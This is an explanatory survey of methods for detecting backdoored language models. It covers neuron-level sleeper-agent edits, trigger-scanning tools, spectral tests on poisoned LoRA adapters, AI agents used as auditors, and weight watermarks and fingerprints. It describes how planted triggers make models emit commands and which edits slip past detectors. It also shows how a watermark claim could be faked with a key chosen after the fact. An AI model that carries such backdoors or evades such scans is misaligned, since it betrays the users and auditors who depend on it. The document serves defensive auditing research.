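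One of them, the *three-projection sum*, adds the logarithms of the lengths of a neuron's three vectors, which gives the logarithm of their product. It then measures how far this sum is from the layer's median. In a hypothetical layer with a median sum of 0 and a typical deviation of 0.2, a neuron with lengths 2, 2 and 3 has a product of 12 and a sum of 2.48, about twelve typical deviations from the median. The product is a better measure than any single length because neurons with different lengths can behave identically. For example, doubling $w_{\text{in}}$ and halving $w_{\text{out}}$ changes neither the neuron's behavior nor the product.

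There is also a mathematical reason to expect a large product. The Swish function never returns a number larger in size than its input, and a dot product can't exceed the product of the two lengths. A neuron's contribution to the residual stream therefore satisfies

$$\lVert a\,w_{\text{out}} \rVert \le \lVert w_{\text{gate}} \rVert \, \lVert w_{\text{in}} \rVert \, \lVert w_{\text{out}} \rVert \, \lVert x \rVert^2$$

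where $x$ is the rescaled residual stream that the neuron reads. A neuron that has to make a contribution of a certain length needs a product of at least that length divided by $\lVert x \rVert^2$. Zeng and colleagues extend the argument to a command of several tokens with one neuron for each. They prove that a simple threshold on the product would flag every edited neuron, provided that the pushes are strong and distinct enough. If no healthy neuron in the layer exceeded the threshold, the scan would flag exactly the edited ones. The proof does not cover the standardised feature that the detector actually uses, and the guaranteed minimum falls when more neurons share the work.

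*Rank agreement* replaces lengths with positions in a ranking. The detector ranks the layer's $N$ neurons three times, by the length of each kind of vector, and gives each neuron the score

$$\sum_{k=1}^{3} \Big( \ln N - \ln \min(r_k,\; N + 1 - r_k) \Big)$$

where $r_k$ is the neuron's position in ranking $k$. The score is high for a neuron near the top or bottom of all three rankings. With 12,000 neurons, one that comes first in all three scores 28.2, while one in the middle of all three scores 2.1. If the three rankings were unrelated, the best score in the layer would usually be about 16. They are probably related in healthy models too, because a neuron that matters a great deal can end up with long vectors of every kind.

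A logistic regression puts the five features on a common scale, multiplies each by a weight learned from examples, and converts the sum into a probability that the checkpoint contains an edit. The detector flags a checkpoint when this probability exceeds 0.5.

### How the detector performed

Zeng and colleagues assembled 114 edited checkpoints and 103 unedited public ones. They fitted the regression on 151 of these and tested it on the other 66. They also fitted a separate regression for each feature and for each group of features, which shows how much each one contributes:

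| Features used | Edited checkpoints flagged (of 35) | Clean checkpoints flagged (of 31) |
|---|---|---|
| Gate and up alignment | 27 | 4 |
| Token alignment | 27 | 3 |
| Write magnitude | 25 | 5 |
| These three together | 28 | 3 |
| Three-projection sum | 29 | 14 |
| Rank agreement | 30 | 10 |
| These two together | 32 | 10 |
| All five | 32 | 3 |

With all five features, the detector finds 91.4 per cent of edited checkpoints and wrongly flags 9.7 per cent of clean ones. The features based on vector lengths across the whole layer find the most edited checkpoints, but they also flag a third or more of the clean ones, because many clean models contain a neuron with very unusual lengths. Adding the other three features removes seven of the ten false alarms without losing a detection. A randomly chosen edited checkpoint from the test has a higher combined score than a randomly chosen clean one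 98 per cent of the time.

This is good evidence that Lazarus edits leave a trace that a scanner can find without a clean copy, but much weaker evidence of how the detector would perform on a stranger's upload. The 114 edited checkpoints come from only three base models (Nemotron-Terminal-8B, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B-IT) and two kinds of trigger. Each of the six combinations supplied 19 checkpoints, 18 of which were the same edit with different settings for a final tuning step. The researchers split the checkpoints at random instead of holding out whole models for the test, so the test included edited checkpoints that were very similar to ones the detector was trained on.

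The clean checkpoints raise another doubt, because only three of the 103 were the base models themselves and the rest were other models. A classifier could do well on this test partly by recognising the weights of Nemotron, Qwen and Gemma, whether or not somebody had edited them. Harmless fine-tunes of the same three models would be a useful control, as would edited versions of a model the classifier was not trained on. Zeng and colleagues say that the detector still needs tests on other families of edits.

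Even if the false-positive rate held up elsewhere, roughly one false alarm per ten clean models would be unmanageable on a hub with millions of models. The detector is more useful to an auditor with a single suspicious model, because the scores show which neurons to examine more closely.

The paper names a public GitHub repository, `microsoft/lazarus`, but it may not contain a ready-to-run detector. The appendix defines all five features precisely enough for a programmer to compute them from the file. Reproducing the classifier also requires its learned weights, or a collection of edited and clean checkpoints for fitting new ones.

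The features cover only the last feed-forward layer, so a low score says nothing about the layers before it.

### Using a language model as the auditor

Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes the threat as detectable by frontier agents, meaning agents built on the most capable language models. Zeng and colleagues tested this on the same 217 checkpoints with GPT-6 Astra from OpenAI and Claude Opus 5.5 from Anthropic. Each agent received one complete checkpoint per session and had up to two hours to inspect the weights and run the model. It had no reference weights, no attack code and no hint about the trigger or the location of an edit. At the end it had to answer "tampered", "clean" or "undetermined":

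| Auditor | Checkpoints | Judged tampered | Judged clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 83 | 0 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 clean | 1 | 0 | 102 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 64 | 47 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 clean | 2 | 96 | 5 |

GPT-6 Astra wrongly flagged only one clean model, and Claude Opus 5.5 only two. Both had lower false positive rates than the feature-based detector, although that detector found a larger share of the edits in its smaller test. The agents were less useful for confirming that a checkpoint was clean. GPT-6 Astra never judged one clean, and a third of the checkpoints that Claude Opus 5.5 judged clean (47 of 143) contained a planted command.

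In an earlier, smaller trial, a session with Claude Opus 5 found all seven edited neurons in a Nemotron checkpoint and recovered the text they were supposed to produce. The result is less impressive than it looks because the instructions had included a neuron number as an example, and by coincidence it was one of the edited neurons. Zeng and colleagues disclose this and call the trial an audit with a location cue. A parallel session wrongly reported tampering in the unedited Nemotron checkpoint after finding an attention sink, a very large activation that healthy language models commonly develop on a token that carries little meaning, often the first one in the text.

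Dimitris Papailiopoulos, who co-wrote the paper, said on Microsoft's research blog that agents can spot these edits if asked to look. But he added that reliable detection requires a comparison with the original weights, and that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe", as Pogorelec reports. The audit results support these caveats at least as well as they support his claim that agents can spot the edits.

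### Neural Sentinel

Tanveer's scanner, Neural Sentinel, can also work without a reference model, but mainly by running the checkpoint. It collects evidence in four stages and produces a verdict in a fifth.

Only the first stage compares weights, and the scanner skips it when there is no reference. When there is one, the scanner subtracts it from the checkpoint, looks for changes concentrated in a few directions, and gives each row a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which the row's change exceeds the average. It flags any row above 3. This can expose a very small edit. In one backdoored copy of the language model Phi-2, only 6,092 of 2.78 billion parameters had changed, and the most extreme row had a z-score of 226.

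The test also flags harmless models. Tanveer found a highest z-score of 14.6 in a backdoored fine-tune and 14.1 in a benign fine-tune of the same model. A threshold of 3 is low for matrices with thousands of rows, because about 16 of 12,000 rows would exceed it by chance if the changes followed a normal distribution. Comparing rows only with others in the same file would be a different method, and Tanveer notes that it would need its own validation.

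In the second stage, Neural Sentinel searches for possible triggers by inserting rare, special and added tokens into the input, one candidate at a time, and checking the output for suspicious patterns. Special tokens have a technical role, such as marking the end of a message. In the third stage, it measures the model's internal activations on ordinary text and looks for candidates that produce unusual ones. In the fourth stage, it places the candidates in realistic chat messages and searches the replies for commands that would start a program, download a file or read one. It analyses these commands as text and never executes them.

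The final stage chooses between three verdicts. "Backdoored" requires a serious command in a reply from the fourth stage, so an anomaly in the weights is never enough by itself. Weaker evidence, such as an unusual activation, leads to "suspicious". The verdict is "clean" only if there is no such evidence.

When the scanner does reach that verdict, it gives the auditor something to check. In a modified copy of Phi-4-mini, it found a token that made the model request `notepad.exe`, the Windows text editor. In a modified Llama model with eight billion parameters, six candidate tokens led to requests for the calculator. Both programs are harmless stand-ins for an attacker's program, but the link from a specific input to a specific command is far more persuasive than a high anomaly score. The recorded scans took between 6.6 and 145.6 seconds.

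In the test on 22 models, the scanner never returned the verdict "clean". It labeled every model either "backdoored" or "suspicious", and all seventeen clean models came out as "suspicious". Its reports on the clean models listed anomalies on rare or special tokens, which are to be expected because a model reacts to such tokens differently from ordinary words.

The scanner identified four of the five backdoored models, but this isn't an independent measurement, because Tanveer used results from these models to design the verdict rule. Earlier versions had raised false alarms over a harmless tutorial on base64, a way of writing binary data as text, and over code-like strings that clean GPT-2 and Llama models produced after certain tokens. The rule now ignores such strings unless they form a command in a realistic context. It therefore gave no false "backdoored" verdicts on models used to design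 it. Three of the five backdoored models were also related versions of one Llama model, so the five aren't all separate cases. The model that the scanner missed was a version packaged for Ollama, and the cause is unresolved.

Neural Sentinel searches for triggers by testing a selection of individual tokens, so it can miss a Lazarus trigger, which can be any ordinary string, including a date or a server name that appears halfway through a task. Tanveer did not test the scanner on Lazarus edits. Its verdict rule can also miss backdoors that don't write commands. When Tanveer edited a GPT-2 model to produce chosen text that contained no command, the scanner could reproduce the structural anomaly but rated the model only "suspicious", the same verdict every clean model received.

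## Detecting poisoned fine-tunes and adapters from their spectrum

Comparing neurons works when an attacker has rewritten a few of them. A poisoned fine-tune may leave no unusual neuron, so scanners look at the change to a whole weight matrix and use the singular values of that change to measure how many directions it acts along.

### Why a backdoor might leave a trace

A backdoor is usually a simple rule that makes the model give a certain response when a trigger appears. The simplest change to a weight matrix that implements such a rule maps one input direction, which the trigger activates, to one output direction, which leads to the response. That change alone would have a single nonzero singular value, whereas learning to answer many kinds of question should require changes along many directions. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Weight space Detection of Backdoors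 in LoRA Adapters*, argue that the backdoor's rule dominates the weight change and so concentrates its spectrum. Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026), in *Z-PEFT*, add that a backdoor has to override the model's earlier behaviour, whereas ordinary fine-tuning mostly extends it.

This is a tendency at best, because a poisoned adapter normally learns a real task too, and its spectrum reflects both the task and the poisoning. If only 1 per cent of the training examples contain the trigger, the real task may account for most of the change.

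LoRA adapters are convenient to scan because the file holds the two thin matrices $B$ and $A$, whose product is the change itself. The auditor doesn't need the base model, or even the full product. Any thin matrix can be split into a part $Q$, whose columns have length one and are at right angles to each other, and a small square part $R$. If $B = Q_B R_B$ and $A^\top = Q_A R_A$, then

$$BA = Q_B\,(R_B R_A^\top)\,Q_A^\top$$

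Multiplying by the two $Q$ matrices doesn't change the nonzero singular values, so for a rank-16 adapter the auditor can compute them from a 16 by 16 matrix instead of a 4,096 by 4,096 one.

After an adapter is merged into the base weights, an auditor has to subtract a reference model to recover the change. Suppose the adapter changed a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix by 0.5 per cent of its Frobenius norm, spread equally over sixteen directions. Storing the merged weights as bfloat16 adds rounding error, but this spreads over all 4,096 directions, so each of the adapter's singular values would still be roughly 25 times the error's largest. With the simple 4-bit rounding described earlier, the error's largest singular value would be more than twice the adapter's, so the error would hide the change.

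### Measuring concentration

Let $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge \sigma_r$ be the singular values, and let $p_i$ be each one's share of their sum. Two statistics describe how concentrated they are, the share of the largest value and the entropy:

$$E = p_1 = \frac{\sigma_1}{\sum_j \sigma_j}, \qquad H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Here are both for two invented spectra, each with a sum of 10:

| Singular values | Share of the largest, $E$ | Entropy, $H$ |
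|---|---|---|
| 8, 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| 3, 2.5, 2.5, 2 | 0.30 | 1.38 |

The entropy of the flat spectrum is close to the maximum for four values, $\ln 4 = 1.39$. The effective rank, $e^H$, is the number of equal singular values that would have the same entropy. It is about 2 for the concentrated spectrum and almost 4 for the flat one.

Definitions vary between papers, so a threshold is useless without the definition it was set for. In many detectors, $E$ is called the "energy concentration", though energy more often refers to squared singular values. If the values were squared, the two shares in the table would be 0.98 and 0.35. The maximum entropy also rises with the adapter's rank, from 2.08 at rank 8 to 2.77 at rank 16, so comparing the entropies of adapters with different ranks can be misleading.

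A third statistic is kurtosis, which mlab-sh's scanner applies to whole layers. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues first computed it over all the entries of the matrix $BA$, while Pitzalis and colleagues compute it over the singular values. Detectors commonly add two measures of size, $\sigma_1$ and the Frobenius norm $\sqrt{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}$. Both depend on a scaling constant in the adapter's configuration, so the auditor has to multiply $BA$ by it before computing them. The constant doesn't affect $E$ or $H$.

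### Twenty numbers for each adapter

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues have published two versions of a detector that uses these five statistics. Both versions read only layer 21 and pass the statistics to a logistic regression. The first version, dated 16 February 2026, adds together the adapter's changes to the layer's four attention matrices (query, key, value and output) and describes each adapter with five numbers. The revised version computes the statistics for each matrix separately, which gives 20 numbers.

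The first version's adapter set has 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model from Meta. The clean ones come from eight public datasets of instructions, reasoning problems, questions, code and language tests. Half of the poisoned ones respond to a rare token and half to a particular phrase or context. The trigger appears in 1, 3 or 5 per cent of the training examples. In a test on 50 clean and 50 poisoned adapters, this version flagged 48 of the poisoned ones and one clean one, a detection rate of 96 per cent and a false-positive rate of 2 per cent. The abstract gives the false-positive rate as less than 2 per cent.

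The revised version covers three model families, Llama, Qwen and Gemma, again with 50 clean and 50 poisoned test adapters for each. It detected every poisoned adapter and flagged no clean ones, but 50 clean adapters per family are too few to show that the real false-positive rate is very low.

The revised version is the better starting point for an auditor who wants to reproduce the method. In Llama-3.2-3B, the key and value matrices are smaller than the other two, so the sum in the first version is undefined as written. That version also contains an impossible worked example. It gives one adapter a largest singular value of 8.5 and a share of 0.92, so the adapter's singular values add up to about 9.2. But it lists the Frobenius norm as 12.3, and a Frobenius norm can never exceed that sum. This error need not affect the test results, because the example is only an illustration.

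The revised version also tests how layer and rank affect the separation between clean and poisoned adapters, which it measures with a composite score from 0 to 1. At rank 16, the score was 0.27 in layer 3, 0.07 in layer 9, 0.79 in layer 21 and 0.74 in layer 27. Rank mattered much less. In layer 21, the score was 0.61 at rank 8 and still 0.75 at rank 32, although the first version had warned that a backdoor would blend into the noise above rank 16.

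When the spectrum is concentrated, its strongest direction can sometimes also reveal the planted response. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested adapters poisoned to make the model output a word such as "HACKED". They took the strongest direction of the change to the attention output matrix and listed the 20 tokens it promoted most, much as in the token-alignment test for planted neurons. They then recorded the position of the first token related to the response, counting 21 if there was none. The average was 21.0 for clean adapters. For poisoned adapters, it was 20.35 when 1 per cent of the training examples contained the trigger, 9.59 at 3 per cent and 4.75 at 5 per cent. Finding the response among the listed tokens is much stronger evidence of poisoning than a high spectral score, but it seldom happens when the poisoning is weak.

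The detector needs a new labelled set of clean and poisoned adapters for each model family. In a comparison of 2,104 adapters, the spectra grouped mainly by family, and poisoning shifted them within each group.

### Attacks missing from the training data

All the poisoned adapters in those tests were made with the same few recipes as those in the training data, but an auditor can't assume that an attacker will use one of them. Pitzalis and colleagues therefore tested detectors on attacks they had left out of the training data. They used PADBench, a public collection of 13,300 adapters that *PEFTGuard* (2024) introduced along with a detector of the same name.

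The PEFTGuard detector passes the complete changes to the query and value matrices through a neural network. For the language model Llama-2-7B, these changes contain more than a billion numbers per adapter. Pitzalis and colleagues' detector, Z-PEFT, reduces this to about 49,000. Each attention matrix consists of blocks called heads, which work in parallel. Z-PEFT computes 16 spectral statistics for every head in every layer, once for the query change, once for the value change and once for their sum. A logistic regression then combines these statistics.

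The table gives accuracy on adapters trained to sort news articles by topic. Accuracy is the share of all adapters, clean and poisoned, that a detector classified correctly. The four attacks use different triggers: a fixed sentence (InsertSent), rare words (RIPPLES), a grammatical structure (Syntactic) and a writing style (StyleBkd).

| Attack | PEFTGuard, attack in training data | PEFTGuard, attack left out | Z-PEFT, attack in training data | Z-PEFT, attack left out |
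|---|---|---|---|---|
| InsertSent | 98.3% | 77.6% | 92.0% | 93.1% |
| RIPPLES | 100% | 81.3% | 98.0% | 89.3% |
| Syntactic | 99.3% | 82.0% | 94.0% | 90.4% |
| StyleBkd | 100% | 87.2% | 100% | 96.8% |

PEFTGuard's average falls from 99.4 per cent on known attacks to 82.0 per cent on unseen ones, and Z-PEFT's falls from 96.0 to 92.4 per cent. The comparison is a little unfair to PEFTGuard, because Pitzalis and colleagues stopped its training after 24 hours and almost three passes through the data. Training Z-PEFT took 31 minutes. The figures for known and unseen attacks also come from different training sets, so small differences, such as Z-PEFT's apparent gain on InsertSent, mean little.

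When testing on unseen attacks, Pitzalis and colleagues set each threshold using the true number of poisoned adapters in the test, which an auditor would not know. Their main measure, the AUC, needs no threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned adapter scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Over the four unseen attacks, the average AUC was 0.94 for Z-PEFT, 0.84 for PEFTGuard and 0.47 for the first version of the February detector.

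That last result is a serious warning about the February detector's 96 per cent detection rate, but it doesn't show that the whole approach fails. PADBench contains only the query and value changes, so the detector could use only two of its four matrices. The detector's developers had also chosen layer 21 for a different model. Pitzalis and colleagues did not test the revised version, which uses 20 numbers.

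Z-PEFT also fails badly on some kinds of adapter that are missing from its training data. One set of adapters in PADBench had learned to comply with harmful requests when a trigger appeared. The AUC on this set was 1.00 when the training data included such adapters, but 0.64 when it did not. The results were worse for AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA that gives different matrices different ranks during training. With no AdaLoRA adapters in the training data, the AUC was 0.26 and the accuracy 28.8 per cent, because Z-PEFT mostly scored clean adapters as more suspicious than poisoned ones. Leaving out any one of LoRA, DoRA, LoRA+ or QLoRA, which are more similar methods, barely mattered, and the AUC was still at least 0.99. On unseen ranks from 8 to 2,048, it was at least 0.96.

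An adapter's configuration normally states its method and rank, so an auditor can check whether a detector's training data included both, but the auditor can't check this for an unknown attack. Pitzalis and colleagues found no single statistic that exposed every attack. Their detector relied mostly on concentration and kurtosis for RIPPLES, and on a measure of effective dimension for AdaLoRA. They planned to release their code once a conference or journal accepted the paper.

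*Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (November 2026), from the security company CrowdStrike, presents a two-stage approach to detecting backdoored adapters before deployment.

### Reading the strongest directions

Singular values measure the strength of each direction in a weight change, but not its effect on the model. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) use the directions as well. Their open-source tool, WeightWatch, works on both full fine-tunes and adapters if the auditor has the base model. It subtracts the base weights and takes the 20 strongest output directions from each layer's attention output matrix and feed-forward output matrix.

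The rest of the method requires running the model. WeightWatch records the range of cosines between the model's internal activations and each direction during ordinary conversations. It then flags any input whose cosine with a direction falls outside the recorded range, and widens the range to include the new value. A trigger should produce an extreme cosine with a direction that the backdoor uses.

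Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine combinations of training method and trigger. In eight, the tool flagged between 93 and 100 per cent of the triggered conversations the first time the trigger appeared. In the ninth it flagged 67 per cent, probably because the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the ordinary conversations. It flagged fewer than 1 per cent of ordinary inputs in all nine. This is the share of inputs flagged, whereas the adapter detectors' false-positive rates are shares of clean models, so the two cannot be compared. In an audit before deployment, the tool can expose a backdoor only if the test conversations include the trigger.

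In one of the backdoored models, the direction that separated triggered prompts from the rest was only the twelfth strongest in its matrix. A scanner that checked just the largest singular value would have missed this direction. The base model also matters. When Zhong and Raghunathan applied the method directly to a model's weights, without subtracting the base model's, detection ranged from perfect to nearly random.

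### Backdoor or narrow fine-tune?

A concentrated spectrum is evidence of a backdoor only if harmless adapters rarely have such a spectrum. The theory gives reason to doubt this, because many harmless tasks are simple rules too. An adapter that makes a model answer in a fixed format, or sort messages into two categories, might also change the weights mostly along a few directions. The clean adapters in the tests by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues had learned to follow general instructions, solve maths problems or answer questions, which are mostly broader tasks. None were trained on the code or classification datasets in the clean collection. The detector's false-positive rate could therefore be much higher on narrow tasks.

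Zhong and Raghunathan's audit of ordinary chat models shows that strong directions often have innocent causes. They ran a million conversations through three popular models and had a language model describe the conversations that scored highest and lowest on each direction. The descriptions mentioned emoji for 26 directions in Qwen 2.5, but only one in OLMo and two in Llama 3.1. In a follow-up test, Qwen used emoji in half of its answers, compared with 26 per cent for OLMo and 6 per cent for Llama. Other directions concerned maths problems and prompts for the image generator Midjourney. A direction can show what the fine-tuning emphasised, whether or not anybody meant to hide it.

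Spectra can also distinguish training goals in adapters without backdoors. In *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, Paul (2026) made 38 such adapters for Llama-3.2-3B, training some to prefer harmful answers and others to prefer unhelpful ones with the same method and settings. A classifier based on spectral statistics and directions separated these two groups perfectly, but the test set had only five adapters.

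Paul made another group of adapters without training, by writing a direction from the model's activations straight into the adapter. They are an artificial case because they reduced the model's output to repeated tokens. The resulting change had essentially one nonzero singular value, the most concentrated spectrum possible. By that measure alone, these adapters would look more suspicious than almost any real backdoor. But a classifier trained on the other adapters scored every one of them lower than every adapter trained to prefer harmful or unhelpful answers. As with AdaLoRA, the way the adapter was made mattered more than its purpose.

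The fairest comparison is between clean and poisoned adapters trained for the same narrow task. Pitzalis and colleagues' news adapters allow this comparison because they all learned to sort articles by topic. An AUC of 0.94 on unseen attacks suggests that a backdoor can leave a trace beyond the one left by training on a narrow task.

Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, made a similar comparison with less encouraging results. All the adapters learned to label prompts as harmless or as attempts to hijack a language model. The poisoned ones also learned to call any prompt harmless if it began with a certain citation. Lelle trained them on two versions of Qwen 2.5, one with 1.5 billion parameters and one with 7 billion, and measured how well various statistics separated clean from poisoned:

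| Statistic | AUC, 1.5 billion parameters | AUC, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in the size of the change between matrices | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| Average size of the change in feed-forward matrices | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Average entropy in feed-forward matrices | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| Average entropy in all matrices | 0.81 | 0.66 |

Poisoned adapters tended to have lower entropy, as the theory predicts. In the smaller model, however, measures of size detected poisoning better than entropy did, and no measure worked well in the larger one. There were only four clean adapters for each model, against 30 poisoned adapters for the smaller and 19 for the larger, so the exact values are uncertain.

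In the larger model, the main cause of variation was the random seed, which sets an adapter's starting weights and the order of its training examples. Changing the seed could shift the first statistic in the table more than twice as much as going from the lowest to the highest number of poisoned examples tested. Thresholds also failed to transfer between ranks. The one that worked perfectly at rank 16 caught no poisoned adapters at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32.

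A concentrated spectrum therefore shows that training pushed the model hard in a few directions, which can happen with either a backdoor or a narrow harmless task. To tell them apart, an auditor could train several clean adapters for the task the uploader describes, using the same base model, method and rank but different seeds, and check whether the suspect falls outside their range. Even this would not be enough in some cases, since 11 of Lelle's 19 poisoned adapters for the larger model scored below the highest of the four clean ones on the first statistic.

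## Looking for an owner's watermark or a known ancestor

A search for an owner's watermark looks for exact bits that the owner chose in advance, whereas a spectral scan can only show that an adapter is unusual. A search for a known ancestor is nearly as specific, because the auditor has the ancestor's weights or a summary of them. Neither search detects tampering by itself. But identifying the ancestor is useful because a model can inherit a backdoor from it, and because an auditor has to know which reference model to use when comparing rows.

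### Reading a watermark with a secret key

Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017), in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, introduced the basic method. The owner chooses a layer and reduces its weights to a list of numbers, $w$. The secret key is a matrix $X$ with one row for each bit of the watermark and one column for each number in the list. To read bit $j$, the owner multiplies each number in row $j$ by the corresponding weight, adds up the results and looks at the sign:

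$$b_j = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \sum_i X_{ji}\, w_i \ge 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the weights are 0.2, −0.1 and 0.4. A key row of 1, 2, −1 gives a sum of −0.4, so the bit is 0. A row of −1, 1, 2 gives 0.5, so the bit is 1.

The owner embeds the watermark during training by adding a penalty for sums with the wrong sign. A network usually has far more weights than its task requires, so training can find weights that do the task and also give the right bits. Uchida and colleagues embedded 256 bits in a small image classifier, which mislabelled 7.97 per cent of test images, compared with 8.04 per cent for an unmarked one. When they edited a finished network until every bit was correct, without also training it on its task, the error rate rose to 10.57 per cent.

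The marked layer had 36,864 weights. Uchida and colleagues averaged them across the layer's 64 filters (the image classifier's counterpart of neurons) to get 576 numbers. These averages stay the same if somebody reorders the filters. The owner of a language model could likewise average the rows of a gate matrix to get 4,096 numbers.

The choice of key affects how visible the mark is. A key that read each bit from a single number pushed many weights to unusually large values, which someone without the key could notice. A key of random numbers spread each bit over the whole list and left the distribution of weights almost unchanged. Uchida and colleagues used random keys in their later tests, where the mark survived fine-tuning with no bit errors.

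### The chance of a false match

An unmarked network should match about half the expected bits. In one of Uchida and colleagues' tests, 136 of the 256 bits (53.1 per cent) were wrong. Coin tosses would get 128 wrong on average, give or take about 8.

The comparison with coin tosses is exact if the owner draws every number in the key independently from a normal distribution centred on zero. Each row is then equally likely to give a positive or a negative sum, independently of the other rows. This holds for any unmarked model, whatever its weights, because the randomness comes from the key. An unmarked model therefore matches all 64 bits of a 64-bit watermark with probability $2^{-64}$, or about 5 in 100 billion billion.

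Later changes to a marked model can flip a few bits, so an owner may want to accept an imperfect match. The chance that an unmarked model matches at least 56 of 64 bits is the chance of at most eight wrong ones:

$$\frac{1}{2^{64}} \sum_{k=0}^{8} \binom{64}{k} = \frac{5{,}130{,}659{,}561}{2^{64}} \approx 2.8 \times 10^{-10}$$

That is about 3 in 10 billion. The table shows how quickly the chance rises if the owner accepts more errors. The last column assumes the owner tries one key on 3,273,389 unmarked models, the number of public repositories in Düzgün's scan of Hugging Face.

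| Bits that must match | Chance for one unmarked model | Expected false matches on the hub |
|---|---|---|
| 64 of 64 | 0.00000000000000000005 | practically none |
| 56 of 64 | 0.0000000003 | 0.0009 |
| 48 of 64 | 0.00004 | 127 |

Requiring 56 matches allows for eight damaged bits and still makes a false alarm very unlikely. Requiring only 48 could lead the owner to wrongly accuse more than a hundred developers. False matches would also come in clusters. A key that happened to match an unmarked base model would probably match most of its fine-tunes too, because their weights are close to the base model's.

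### Keys chosen after the fact

These probabilities hold only if the owner fixed the key before seeing the model. Anyone who already has the weights can "find" any message in a clean model. They draw a random key, read the 64 bits and reverse all the signs in each row of the key that gave the wrong bit. On average this changes 32 rows, and then all 64 bits match the message. The altered key looks as random as the original, so nobody can detect the change by inspecting the key.

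Trying random keys until one matches also works, but it takes about 3.6 billion keys, on average, to match at least 56 bits of an unmarked model. An honest owner can do a milder version of this by trying a key on many layers and reporting only the best result. With 100 attempts, the chance of a false match at 56 bits rises to about 3 in 100 million. That is still tiny, but others can calculate it only if the owner discloses the number of attempts.

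A claimant therefore needs evidence of when they chose the key. They can create it by publishing a SHA-256 hash of the key on a date that others can verify, together with the message, the chosen layer and the number of bits that must match. The claimant can keep the key secret until a dispute and then show that it produces the published hash.

A claimant must publish the key's hash before the release of the weights that supposedly contain the mark. If the hash only had to predate the dispute, somebody could fit a key to another company's public model, publish the hash and later claim every new fine-tune of that model.

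Even a properly dated key may not settle who owns a model, because a second party can add another watermark. When Uchida and colleagues added a second 256-bit watermark to the largest of the three layers they tested, only 0.4 per cent of the first watermark's bits changed. Both parties could then show a convincing match, and the dates would be the only way to tell whose came first.

### From watermarks to fingerprints

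A watermark helps only an owner who added it before releasing the model. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups worked on identifying models by fingerprints, which are traces that nobody planted. Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, argued that fingerprints are necessary because continued training can erase watermarks. But most of the weaknesses they discuss concern watermarks in generated text, which work differently from watermarks in weights.

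A fingerprint is possible because developers normally start training from random weights, and training doesn't remove every trace of them. In *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026), researchers trained small language models on about 10 billion tokens and could still match each one to its own random starting point. Models that started from different random weights had different fingerprints even when they were trained on the same data in the same order.

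The simplest test is to treat the same matrix from each model as one long list of numbers and compute the cosine between the two lists. If fine-tuning has moved a matrix by 0.5 per cent of its length, the cosine with the original is above 0.9999. For two independent random matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, it is typically about 0.0002 above or below zero. The test fails if somebody has reordered the neurons or changed the number of layers, so ancestry tools also compare quantities that don't require exact alignment.

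Fingerprints have no randomly drawn key, so the coin-toss calculation can't give their false-positive rate. To estimate that rate, an auditor has to measure or assume how similar unrelated models are.

### Cisco's Model Provenance Kit

Cisco's *Model Provenance Kit* is an open-source command-line tool that tests whether two language models share an ancestor. Cisco had published it by 30 April 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026). The tool can compare any two models whose weights are available, or scan one model against a database of known fingerprints. At release, the database covered about 150 base models from more than 45 families.

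The tool first compares the two configurations without loading any weights. Cisco says that models with identical architecture specifications "can be confidently classified as related" at this stage. An auditor should treat such a result with caution, because Cisco also notes that models from Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral use the same building blocks, and that a configuration can't show whether somebody copied the weights.

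If the configurations leave the question open, the tool computes five scores from the weights:

| Score | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Embedding Anchor Similarity | How the token vectors lie relative to one another |
| Embedding Norm Distribution | The lengths of the token vectors, which partly reflect how common the words are |
| Norm Layer Fingerprint | The small sets of weights that rescale the residual stream |
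| Layer Energy Profile | How the size of the weights varies from layer to layer |
| Weight-Value Cosine | The weights themselves, in a sample of corresponding layers |

The tool takes a weighted average of these, which falls between 0 and 1, and reports a shared origin if the average is above 0.70. It leaves out any score it can't compute, for example because the models have different numbers of layers. The tool also compares the models' tokenizers but doesn't count the result. Independent developers often use the same tokenizer, as the makers of StableLM and Pythia did, so counting it would cause false positives.

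Cisco tested the tool on 55 related and 56 unrelated pairs of models and reports four errors. These involved drastic changes, such as training a four-layer model to imitate a twelve-layer one or rebuilding the vocabulary for a specialised field, so all four appear to be related pairs that the tool missed. The tool correctly found no relation between models that shared only a tokenizer, or between Llama 2 and OpenLLaMA, an independent reproduction of Llama.

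Finding no false positives among 56 pairs is encouraging for a comparison of two models, but a database scan makes many comparisons. If each unrelated base model had a 1 per cent chance of a false match, independently of the others, a scan of 150 of them would produce at least one false match 78 per cent of the time. The closest match in a scan is therefore only a candidate parent until further comparison confirms it.

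### Qwen ancestry in NVIDIA's models

In August 2026, Cisco and a company called VAIL tested whether a model's ancestry can still be detected after another company has trained and renamed it. *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) covers NVIDIA's Nemotron models. NVIDIA built some of these on Alibaba's Qwen, some on Meta's Llama and some on its own base models, and it documents these origins, so the researchers could check the fingerprints against them. Nemotron-Terminal-8B, in which Zeng and colleagues planted neurons, is one of the Qwen-based models.

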